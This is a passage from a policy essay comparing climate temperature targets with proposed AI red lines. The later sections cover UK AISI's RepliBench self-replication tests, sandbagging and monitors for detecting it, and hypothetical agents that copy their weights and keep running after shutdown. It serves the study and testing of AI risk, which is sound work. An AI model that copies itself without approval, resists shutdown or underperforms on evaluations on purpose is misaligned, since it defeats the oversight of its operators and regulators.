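A year later in Cancún, governments wrote of holding warming below 2°C and provided for a review that could tighten the limit to 1.5°C. According to MIT, this was the first time an international accord formally included both figures. It is less clear whether governments had agreed to 2°C. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) wrote in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* that they formally adopted the limit in Cancún. Victor replied that the paragraph on 2°C begins with "further recognizes", a phrase negotiators use to set the context when some of them will not accept a stronger statement, and that the text on what the parties "agree" comes later. In either case, Knutti and colleagues report that the parties formally decided in 2012 to pursue action in line with 2°C.

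Small island states and the least developed countries, which were among the most exposed to climate change, had long pressed for a limit of 1.5°C. Crump recalls in *Why a 1/2 degree Celsius matters* that their negotiators' slogan was "1.5 to stay alive". By 2015, more than a hundred countries supported the 1.5°C limit. That year, experts in a dialogue under the convention concluded that 2°C was not a "guardrail" below which warming was safe. They preferred to call it a "defence line" and held that less warming was always better.

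In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions, so the treaty sets a common limit but no formula for sharing the cuts. The IPCC published its report on the difference between 1.5 and 2°C in 2018, three years after the agreement.

The International Court of Justice went further in a July 2025 advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The judges treated 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal, relying on decisions the parties had taken since Paris. They also held that a country's plan must be capable of making an adequate contribution to that goal, so governments do not have complete discretion over its contents. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one gave the limit some legal consequence for individual states, which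 the Paris text had left uncertain.

### Cliff, optimum or meeting place

Temperature rises smoothly, so it isn't obvious why anyone should draw a line across it. Jaeger and Jaeger consider three justifications.

One is that the line marks a physical cliff, beyond which the climate changes abruptly. The example they examine most closely is the Atlantic circulation, a system of currents that warms the regions around the North Atlantic. Experts asked for the probability that it would break down this century gave answers from 0 to 80%. Computer simulations suggested that a breakdown was avoidable if warming stayed below 2.5°C. The estimated damage was also smaller than the word "catastrophe" implies, at about $670 million a year for Europe from the additional rise in sea level by the 2080s. (Carlo Jaeger had co-written the assessment they relied on, and it did not analyse the effects on weather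 in the Southern Hemisphere, so the low figure is incomplete.)

The evidence on sea level would require a limit below 2°C, whereas the Atlantic evidence would allow one somewhat above it. The climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues had argued that carbon dioxide, then at 385 parts per million, needed to fall to 350 or lower. Jaeger and Jaeger read the same work as implying that 2°C of warming could raise the seas by more than 30 metres over the next millennia. Knutti and colleagues accept that some local systems have clear thresholds, but found little evidence of a single threshold for the whole planet.

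There can be a reason for a limit even without an abrupt change. The IPCC's *Critical levels and thresholds* distinguishes between thresholds where a system shifts from one state to another and smooth changes whose damage becomes unacceptable past some point. Knutti and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of very hot days rises about sixfold in a world 1°C warmer and more than twentyfold in one 2°C warmer. The change between the two is gradual, but the harm grows much faster than the temperature. People can reasonably decide to set a limit at some level of warming, although the estimate doesn't determine which level.

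Economists have tried to calculate where to set the limit. Let A(T) be the cost of holding warming to T, and D(T) the damage at that temperature. They look for the T that makes the total, A(T) + D(T), smallest. There −A′(T) = D′(T), meaning that a slightly stricter limit would cost as much as the damage it prevented. Nordhaus, who had first suggested 2°C, later used this method and arrived at about 3.5°C, reached around the year 2200. In his figures, lowering the limit by half a degree anywhere between 3 and 4°C cost about $1 trillion and prevented about as much damage, so the total was nearly the same across that range.

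The optimum changes with the assumptions. Jaeger and Jaeger drew curves that fit the figures in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, and these put the optimum near 2°C. They also checked the numbers the European Commission had quoted in 2005 to defend 2°C. By their rough estimate, tightening the limit from 2.5 to 2°C would save about 0.5% of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07%. On those figures, the EU should have chosen a limit of 1°C or even less.

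Jaeger and Jaeger conclude that 2°C is best understood as a focal point, the game theorist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that people settle on because it stands out. They imagine a dozen strangers flown to Paris who will each receive a million dollars if they all meet at noon on Sunday. The strangers cannot arrange a place, but many would go to the Eiffel Tower. Speed limits work similarly. Many European cities chose 50 km/h, and nobody proposes 47 or 53, because drivers need a common number and 50 is an obvious one. On this view, 2°C needed only to be simple, familiar and roughly sensible. Jaeger and Jaeger say that 3°C, or 2°F, might have worked as well.

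This fits the history better than the other two explanations, since the number stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. But the comparison with the Eiffel Tower is imperfect, because every stranger in Paris wants to be where the others are, while a country may do best if the others cut emissions and it does not. A focal point can explain why governments settled on a number, but it gives them little reason to keep to it. Jaeger and Jaeger answer that some countries can prosper while cutting emissions, even if their competitors make no cuts, and that others will follow once they see this. They compare it to the abolition of slavery, which spread as fears of lost competitiveness proved unfounded.

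They were also too confident that the 2°C limit would last. They thought 2°C was a much better focal point than 1.5°C and expected governments to reconsider it only after several decades of experience, but a treaty included the 1.5°C goal five years later.

### The case against the number

Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, published the best-known attack on the limit in *Nature* in 2014. They thought that governments would very probably miss the target, and wrote that it "has allowed politicians to pretend that they are organizing for action" (quoted in UC San Diego's *Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal*).

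Rahmstorf answered that the limit was affordable. The IPCC's median estimate was that staying below 2°C would reduce annual growth in consumption by 0.06 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.94%. He accepted that pessimism about politics might be justified. Victor countered that such results require "heroic assumptions", and Knutti and colleagues partly support him. The scenarios assume that every country takes part and that planners foresee the whole century perfectly. At the time, Knutti's group estimated that the world was heading for 3 to 5°C of warming by 2100. Both sides could be right, because Rahmstorf's estimate was for an efficient world and Victor's objection was about existing governments.

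Kennel also complained in *Ditch the 2C warming goal* (2014) that diplomats who negotiate a temperature "do not know what they are signing up to", because a temperature does not specify what countries must do. Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of “Ditch the 2°C warming goal!”* rejected the claim that the 2°C limit cannot be translated into emissions limits.

Knutti and colleagues explain how a temperature limit translates into emissions for the world as a whole. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted since the industrial revolution, so ΔT ≈ k × E, where E is that total and k is a constant. A limit of L degrees then allows total emissions of about L/k, known as a carbon budget. The budget left in 2015 for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C would have lasted about 30 years at that year's rate of emissions. Since every further tonne uses up some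 of the budget, emissions eventually have to fall to about zero whatever the limit is. This answers Kennel for the world but not for any one country, because the calculation doesn't show how to divide the budget among countries.

Knutti's group objected that the public wrongly believes scientists identified 2°C as a safe level. They called the number a compromise between what seemed possible and what seemed desirable, and said it had helped focus discussion but had not brought about the cuts it required. They also thought the choice between 1.5 and 2°C mattered less than it appeared, because the decisions needed at the time were much the same for both. In their view, governments should agree "how to start, not where to end". The Paris text includes elements of both, with a shared end point and national plans for getting there.

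### What the limit depended on

Governments could agree on a limit partly because they had one thing to measure. According to Knutti and colleagues, a target variable must be clearly related to the harm, measurable now and in the past, affected by human action in ways people understand, and easy to explain. Global temperature largely meets these criteria, though it leaves out ocean acidification.

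Victor and Kennel wanted a basket of "vital signs" instead, such as greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat, Arctic temperatures and extreme weather. Victor pointed out that central banks and trade officials do not rely on a single number, and that the UN's Millennium Development Goals on poverty and health had many indicators. Rahmstorf replied that their proposed index of extreme weather would fluctuate far more than temperature, which strays from its trend by only about 0.1°C in a typical year. Governments would also have to negotiate how much weight to give each indicator in a basket.

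Victor preferred a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations because they are closer to what governments control. Rahmstorf objected that scientists were unsure how much warming a given concentration causes. The IPCC's range for a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5°C. Better estimates might have forced governments to renegotiate an agreed concentration, whereas under a temperature limit they would only need to change the emission paths. *Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming* (Pidcock, 2014) collected reactions from climate scientists, and Rahmstorf noted that none sided with Victor and Kennel.

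The limit also needed a starting point, and "pre-industrial" is not an exact one. The IPCC used 1750, but instrumental records of global temperature go back only to about 1850. Scientists could sensibly use 1850–1900 instead, but changing the period changes how much of its past emissions each country has to answer for, so the choice is also political. Governments accepted the word without settling the date, and Rahmstorf considers the resulting uncertainty minor.

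The IPCC gave governments a common account of the evidence, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. A government could therefore accept its findings on ice sheets or harvests without accepting anyone's opinion of how much warming to allow. The IPCC's 2007 assessment recounts some of the 2°C target's history but does not endorse the number, so Jaeger and Jaeger went slightly too far when they wrote that no IPCC document had ever discussed the target.

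Governments still had to decide how much risk to accept, and on whose behalf. Knutti and colleagues point out that the danger is higher in some places than in others, so a limit based on the global average leaves many people in danger. They add that the world has probably already passed any limit strict enough to protect everyone. For a low-lying island, the difference between 1.5 and 2°C may determine whether people can stay, and measurement could not settle how much weight richer countries should give that against their own costs.

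## Did the AI proposals borrow from climate targets?

The drafters of the red lines borrowed very little from climate policy. The scientists behind the Beijing statement and the organisers of the *Global Call* mostly cite arms control, and neither 2°C nor the Paris Agreement appears in their texts. Others in AI governance did copy climate policy, and said so, but they copied its institutions, such as the expert panel and the framework convention (a treaty that sets a general aim and leaves specific duties to later agreements). A limit like 2°C is harder to copy. An Oxford programme that openly modelled limits for AI on environmental ones needed 45 of them.

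### The precedents the drafters chose

In the Beijing statement, the IDAIS scientists mention one episode from history, the cooperation between scientists and governments during the Cold War, which they write helped avert a nuclear catastrophe. They write that humanity must now coordinate again. The only treaties they name are the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The Cold War comparison suited the meeting, since Chinese and American scientists were trying to agree on something before their governments had.

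The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite eight precedents, none of which is a climate treaty. They use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both negotiated during the Cold War, to show that rivals can agree, and the Chemical Weapons Convention to show that inspectors can verify a ban. They use the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons to show that smaller states and campaign groups can produce binding law even when the largest military powers refuse to join. The other three are a 2005 UN declaration against human cloning and two environmental agreements, the Montreal Protocol and the High Seas Treaty on marine conservation.

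Some of the eight are poor models for a red line. The cloning declaration is not binding. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most states from having nuclear weapons but lets five keep them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, the speaker says the other countries could use nuclear power as compensation. An AI treaty modeled on this one might let the United States and China keep systems that everyone else had to give up, whereas the campaign wants the same thresholds for every developer.

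The organisers don't explain why they left out the Paris Agreement. Citing it probably wouldn't have helped them. They wanted to show that governments can forbid something and enforce the ban, but under Paris each country writes its own plan.

The organisers' other writing follows the same pattern. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which summarises their three-part explainer series, likens behaviour red lines to the safeguards against nuclear meltdowns and aircraft failures. Its contributors take directly from nuclear regulation the principle that an operator must prove an extremely low chance of failure before starting a plant, even without yet knowing how to design one that reliable. They mention a framework convention as a possible form for the agreement, but do not refer to the climate convention. The campaign's research agenda uses aviation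 as its model for acceptable risk, and the treaty it proposes as a historical case study is the Montreal Protocol.

The Call is also linked to arms control through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the chemical weapons ban. Ahmet Üzümcü, who signed the Call, used to head the organisation. In March 2026 it published a report that begins to list ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons. The campaign's organisers think such lists could become the basis for red lines.

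People who have worked on climate also signed the Call. Jean Jouzel was a vice-chair of the IPCC, Riccardo Valentini sat on its board, and Brice Lalonde was France's environment minister. Climate Policy Radar, which maps the world's climate laws, signed as an organisation. These are a few names among several hundred, and signing shows support for the text but doesn't show that the signatory helped to design it.

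### The Montreal Protocol as a model

The Montreal Protocol is the campaign's closest link to climate policy, and it appeals partly because governments agreed on it quickly. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes two steps. The Vienna Convention of 1985 obliged governments to cooperate on standards for ozone-depleting substances but required no direct action. The Protocol, adopted two years later, required direct action. After the climate convention of 1992, governments took five years to agree on emission targets for rich countries at Kyoto and 23 years to reach the Paris Agreement. The organisers of the Global Call gave governments 15 months to reach an agreement, so the ozone example was the more encouraging one.

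Officials could also measure what they were phasing out. Baxter, in *The Architecture of the Threshold*, compares the production of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, with today's supply of high-end computing power. What happens inside an AI model is hard to see, but the chips it depends on are physical, expensive and made in few places. A government could monitor them much as it monitored chemical plants in the 1980s.

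The comparison has two weaknesses. A chlorofluorocarbon damages the ozone layer whoever releases it, while the same chip can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous model. Chemical companies also developed substitutes that they could sell instead. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from 2023, notes that many clean technologies now cost less than polluting ones, but doubts that safe AI will ever have the same advantage over unsafe AI. If it never does, companies will keep a commercial reason to evade the rules.

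The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, whereas a government can leave the Paris Agreement without penalty. One researcher in climate governance would therefore penalize leaving an AI treaty, through lost market access or legal liability. The researcher also wants governments to write capability thresholds into law, so that a company could not release a model that exceeded one. The researcher argues that the ozone negotiators succeeded because scientists gave them specific indicators to act on, but concedes that benchmarks are hard to set while models change so quickly.

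The scientists in Beijing had already proposed something like the trade rule. Under their proposal, a country whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. But there is no sign that they copied the rule from the Montreal Protocol, which they did not mention, and conditions on market access are common in trade policy.

### An IPCC for AI

AI proposals have repeatedly and openly been modelled on the IPCC. In March 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed an international panel on AI, and that December Canada and France announced plans for one based on the IPCC. Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, supported the plan because he thought the IPCC had laid the foundation for the policies that led to the Paris Agreement. He argued that a panel on AI could supply facts, and benchmarks for measuring progress.

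Nicolas Miailhe signed the Global Call and co-founded The Future Society, which now helps to manage the Call. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* still lists his essay alongside the organisation's red-line explainers. The campaign's organisers therefore knew the climate model well. Miailhe had recommended it for assessing evidence, but the organisers drew on arms control for the prohibitions.

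Miailhe also thought a new panel should avoid some of the IPCC's faults. Critics had complained that the IPCC was imprecise about how certain its findings were and paid too little attention to political and cultural differences. He was especially concerned about work that has not been peer reviewed. In AI this includes both serious reports and alarmist articles, so a panel would need a careful way to tell them apart.

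According to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, the United States disliked the plan for the Franco-Canadian panel, which became the Global Partnership on AI a little over a year later. The idea came back in October 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023). They wanted computer scientists to report regularly on what AI models could do and where they might be in three years. Like the IPCC, the panel would do no original research, and it would avoid policy proposals so that governments could trust it. Companies would have a neutral body to report to, even before any law required them to. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported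 that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, also wanted an international body with features of the IPCC and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The following month, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, closed the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park by announcing an international advisory panel. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* objected to the panel as a copy of the IPCC. Governments at the summit also agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, now the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The UN later created an Independent Scientific Panel on AI with a similar job.

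The IPCC took no position on the 2°C limit, so an AI panel modelled closely on it would not produce red lines. The organisers of the Global Call suggest that the UN panel go further and publish a brief on the scientific consensus about "technically clear and verifiable red lines". Scientists can establish whether a test for self-copying works, but deciding whether self-copying is too dangerous to permit also requires a judgement about values, and the IPCC left such judgements to governments.

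### Framework conventions, summits and pledges

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a legal study of a possible framework convention on AI, describes a framework convention as a two-step process in which states first accept loosely specified obligations and then define them in protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for a Canadian think tank, sets out such a treaty. States would first agree on the broad aim of beneficial, safe and inclusive AI and create a Conference of the Parties, which is also the name of the climate convention's governing body. They could then negotiate separate protocols on subjects such as sharing the benefits of AI, preventing concentrations of power and limiting military use.

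Their protocol on safety would come first, and it would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- systems with negligible risk need no common rules;
- systems with manageable risk need a licence;
- systems with tolerable risk may exist only in a joint international laboratory;
- nobody may build a system with unacceptable risk until safety measures bring the risk down.

The word "until" makes the last tier weaker than a red line. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also acknowledge that people could gradually lose control as AI outcompetes them at their jobs, but they focus on weapons and more direct loss of control because those cases are clearer.

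They cite the climate convention in a footnote as one example of the form, together with the UN convention against organised crime. When they discuss how much risk to tolerate, they look to industries such as nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. So they took their procedure for reaching agreement from the climate convention and their standard for tolerable risk from safety engineering. The World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, borrowed more explicitly. In its proposals for the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future, it asked for a framework convention on AI that would draw on the climate convention and the Law of the Sea.

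The evidence of copying is weaker for the AI summits, which governments have held at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Delhi. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, compared them with the annual climate conferences and argued that future summits should learn from those conferences. The two resemble each other mostly in appearance. A climate conference brings together states that have joined a treaty and can take decisions under it, whereas a host government convenes each AI summit and the guests have no treaty to implement.

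Other writers want to copy the Paris Agreement itself. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* notes that governments reached a legally binding agreement on emissions even though the subject was contentious. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes combining voluntary commitments with accountability to other states. It argues that imposing goals from outside does not persuade more countries to take part, but that countries with complete freedom to set their own goals achieve little.

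Voluntary national pledges would be a poor way to write a red line. Countries can pledge different cuts in emissions because every tonne counts equally towards the total. A pledge to build 20% fewer AI systems that copy themselves would make little sense if one such system is already too many. Voluntary commitments suit matters of degree, such as how much each country spends on safety research.

### The imagined cliff edge

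In *Notes from the other existential risk*, written in the summer of 2026, a climate campaigner describes what went wrong with the 1.5°C target. The number was useful because it gave advocates something to hold governments to. But many people came to think of 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures, some with effects that would unfold over a decade and others over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost, and they hastily adopted the message that every fraction of a degree matters.

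The campaigner sees the same habit in debates about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). People argue about when it will arrive and which benchmark will prove it, though there may be no moment when the technology turns from safe to dangerous.

This warning applies only partly to red lines, because a prohibition can survive a breach. International inspectors concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013, and the ban remained in force. A climate target is easier to discredit, because once the world has passed it, it has failed for everyone.

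However, some advocates do argue, as in the campaign's research agenda, that red lines should be drawn early because humanity could pass a point of no return. Nobody knows where that point is. If a system crossed a line and no disaster followed, people might conclude that the danger was imaginary, and governments would find the next line harder to defend. Presenting each line as a ban on a dangerous act, without claiming to know where disaster begins, could reduce this risk.

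The 2023 essay on climate lessons makes a similar argument. Its writer calls the 1.5 and 2°C targets "rallying cries", and thinks that most harms from AI, such as spam, job losses and automated crime, will also grow gradually as systems improve. The one exception is the point at which AI could escape human control. The writer concludes that this point cannot serve as a target because no one can locate it, and that a limit such as one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) would be arbitrary. Red lines on self-copying or resisting shutdown partly avoid this problem, because they prohibit behaviours that would contribute to an escape and don't require anyone to predict how capable a system must be to succeed.

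The campaigner also draws a lesson from the climate movement's attitude to adaptation, meaning preparation for warming that people could not prevent. For years the movement treated adaptation as a form of surrender. Al Gore, the former American vice-president, dismissed it in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008. AI campaigners could make the same mistake if they put all their effort into prohibitions. The campaigner cites researchers at GovAI, who argue that prevention becomes less feasible as more companies learn to build advanced systems, so societies must also prepare to cope with them.

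The campaigner thinks climate advocates relied too heavily on frightening facts as well. In an Anthropic survey, 64% of people worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI that escapes control. Red lines mostly address loss of control, the less common worry.

The campaigner also admits that the comparison has limits. Billions of people cause emissions, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, which may make AI easier to govern. But it is harder to argue for restraint in AI because, unlike fossil fuels, it is promoted as a way to cure cancer. The small number of companies also helps to explain why the drafters preferred prohibitions, since inspectors can visit a few laboratories but could not have visited every car and cement works.

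### A limit without a thermometer

The most important feature of climate targets that the drafters did not adopt is a single measured quantity. The 2023 essay suggests that growing AI capability corresponds to warming, since misinformation, job losses and loss of control all become more likely as systems improve. But its writer thinks nobody can measure AI capability objectively, and that risk is even harder to measure.

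Computing power is the usual substitute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that would forbid the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The draft uses principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier proposal for an AI treaty. Although the cap is called global, it applies to each system separately, whereas a carbon budget limits total emissions. A thousand developers could each train a system just below the cap and all comply.

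*Silicon Boundaries*, a joint project of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, comes closer to a climate target because it deals with the condition of a whole society. It borrows the idea of a "safe operating space" from planetary boundaries, a set of proposed limits on human damage to the Earth's systems. Each of the project's boundaries is the point at which AI begins to erode something a society needs in order to function, such as trust between people or broad participation in the economy. The first version has 45 boundaries in nine categories, from financial stability to mental health. The project's main audience is investors, and it is not a draft treaty.

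Its directors say that their boundaries can move, because a society with better regulation, training and institutions can absorb more AI. In *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns*, Jakob Thomä of Theia contrasts this with the climate, where he says "the physics does not negotiate" and sees relatively clear physical thresholds at 1.5 and 2°C.

He exaggerates the contrast, since governments chose both numbers and the harm from 2°C also depends on how well a country has prepared. The physical part of the climate limit is the temperature measurement, so two governments that disagree about how much warming is acceptable can still use the same record. For AI, they would first have to agree on what to measure. A society could also be improving on some of the 45 boundaries while getting worse on others, so negotiators would need to decide how much weight to give each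 one, as they would have had to with Victor and Kennel's "vital signs".

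## How could anyone test whether a line had been crossed?

Testers can check some red lines much better than others. An AI system has to take a series of definite steps to copy itself onto another computer, and people can test whether it can take each one. No comparable test exists for whether a system has "unduly" increased its power. Even with copying, a system's failure is more informative than its success, and neither proves that the system will never cross the line.

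### Narrowing the grey area

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that policymakers, regulators and experts first describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not. They then work through particular cases in the grey area between the two until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Developers would then have to show that their systems will stay on the acceptable side of the line.

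A few invented cases show why self-replication suits this method. Nobody would object if a system backed up a model's files because an engineer told it to. At the other extreme, a system might rent a server with stolen money, copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) onto it, and keep running there after its developer switches off the original. The grey area includes an agent that starts a second copy of itself with another cloud company because its operator told it to keep a website running through any outage. It also includes an agent that divides a long job among ten temporary copies of itself.

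Drafters can settle both grey cases with factual questions, such as whether a person approved the copy and whether the operator can shut it down. The ten temporary copies would be allowed if the operator had given the agent permission to start them. The copy made for the outage would be allowed if an instruction to prevent outages counted as approval. Drafters could decide that either way, as long as they wrote the answer down. An inspector could then check server logs and payment records to see what had happened.

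The campaign's rule also covers systems that improve themselves, which is harder to test. A system gets better at its job when it writes notes for its own later use or fixes a bug in its own tools. No new server or payment marks the point where routine adjustment becomes forbidden improvement. The campaign's contributors treat copying and improving as a single, fairly testable behaviour, but only copying is fairly testable.

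The method works much less well for power. Inspectors would easily agree that a system may use the servers its operator assigned to it but may not blackmail an administrator for passwords. But suppose a system makes a good argument for more computing power and its manager agrees, or a sales agent does so well that the company lets it set prices too. Even with a complete record of both cases, inspectors could disagree about how much influence the system ought to have. The same request might be reasonable from a scheduling assistant and alarming from a system that runs a power grid, so settling one case would not settle the next.

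Listing special cases, the contributors' fallback, is probably more practical than writing a general definition. For instance, a ban on using passwords that nobody gave the system is about as easy to check as a ban on unapproved copies. But a list would miss any route to power that the drafters hadn't thought of.

### What the self-replication tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of this testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report includes results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

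UK AISI followed 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. They covered four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computers, copying the model onto them, and staying there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

UK AISI nevertheless considered these models unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The tasks were simplified, and testers ran them in a closed environment, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. The best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computers, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. Outside the laboratory, a system would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing.

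If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, and success at one stage made no difference to the next, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If it could keep trying unnoticed, its chance of completing all four at least once in ten attempts would be about 75%. The danger therefore also depends on how quickly people would notice a failed attempt, which the 60% figure does not measure.

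UK AISI says it intended RepliBench to provide evidence that a model cannot replicate itself. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, at least by the routes the testers considered, but one that passes them all still might not be able to put them together. The low scores of 2023 were therefore good evidence that no model could cross the line. Scores above 60% no longer give that reassurance, but they don't show that a model could cross it, so the test becomes less informative as models get closer to the line.

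The meaning of the test results also depends on how the line is worded. The Beijing scientists wanted no system to be *able* to copy itself without approval, so test scores are direct evidence of whether their line has been crossed. If the line forbids only the act of copying, inspectors need to know whether systems replicate without being asked. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that there was "not yet evidence" in late 2025 that models tried to replicate spontaneously.

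Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. When UK AISI gave a leading model better instructions and tools, its score on a set of cyberattack tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The model itself had not changed, so the earlier score partly reflected how well the testers had set it up.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that even models several generations old can do this subtly when told to. It tried to detect sandbagging with monitors that read a model's output and probes that check its internal activity for signs of deception. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Detection is difficult partly because deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake. UK AISI had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted during its tests, but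 its detection methods are too weak for that to be very reassuring.

### Acting before the line

Regulators can allow for unreliable tests by acting before a model reaches the red line. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, after a roundtable and an online workshop with people from companies, universities, civil society and government. They accept that self-replication could be a red line, but want the threshold for action set several levels of ability below it. For help with weapons of mass destruction, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They consider this safety margin especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because developers can't recall them after release.

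They also want some thresholds to apply regardless of a model's safeguards, since users can get around nearly all of them. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent would then exceed such a threshold even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

Every trial also has a margin of error. Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise novices' success rate at a dangerous task by at most 20 percentage points. A trial measures a rise of 15 points, with a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 8 to 22. The measured rise is below the limit, but the interval extends above it. Raman and colleagues write that an interval that overlaps the limit should lead to a larger trial. Small trials produce wide intervals, so this rule would give developers a reason to pay for larger ones.

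The size of the increase depends on what the testers compare the model with. Raman and colleagues use the internet and other ordinary sources as the main baseline, and warn against relying on comparisons with models already on the market. If each new model were allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger would double after about 14 releases, even though no single release added much.

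Their recommendations are strongest on procedure. They explicitly do not draw red lines, and their examples of fully worked-out thresholds use letters instead of numbers. One describes a system that speeds up AI development by "y%", with a "z%" rise in the likelihood of losing control. Jackson and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same researchers, found in 2026 that thresholds were still largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger, but two inspectors could apply it to the same model and disagree.

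Mathematical models of risk might eventually supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues describe one obstacle, which is that the quantities in these models depend on one another. A model with n uncertain quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so ten quantities make 45 pairs. Most current models treat the quantities as independent. The four-stage calculation above does too, and this is probably also wrong, since a system that is good at renting servers is likely to be good at running software on them.

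### What experts agree on

In autumn 2024, Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, and colleagues at the OECD and Oxford asked experts about thresholds for advanced AI systems. They invited 379 people, and the 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a red line as a model capability that is unacceptable regardless of the safeguards around it.

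| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies should pause development and deployment while a red line is exceeded | 1.27 |
| The limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 1.21 |
| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
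| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it. A company that must keep its models under a certain score on a test has a reason to make them do badly on that test, regardless of what else they can do.

The experts cared much more about outside verification than about numerical thresholds. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement. A threshold can be verifiable without being numerical, since an inspector can verify that a system has copied itself. But Schuett and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what information outsiders would need to check a threshold.

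People who worked in the private sector were less worried about weak tests than everyone else (0.67 against 1.46). They were also less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They may know the tests better or have more to lose from strict rules, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

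The researchers acknowledge another limitation of the survey. It did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and its many questions about how to design them may have implied that they were. A public consultation on the OECD's website used open questions instead and drew 45 participants. Three named self-replication as a possible red line, and some doubted that anyone could agree on how to calculate the probability of harm.

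### Concreteness and relevance

Researchers who work on advanced AI were more divided. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the interviews already mentioned, held in August and September 2025. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to take part, including seven who worked at leading AI companies and four who used to. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even those who supported a red line saw problems with putting one into practice.

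The central problem, as a forecaster at a nonprofit described it, was that the more concrete a line is, the further it drifts from the danger it stands for. Other participants suggested milestones that illustrate this. One would be impressed by a system that wrote 10,000 lines of code without an error, and another by a system that trained a seven-billion-parameter model on its own. Testers could check both. But a system could write flawless code under close supervision and pose little danger, while one that made frequent mistakes could still speed up research beyond what people could follow. There is no agreed test for the danger itself, which is that AI systems improve one another until people can no longer understand or steer the process.

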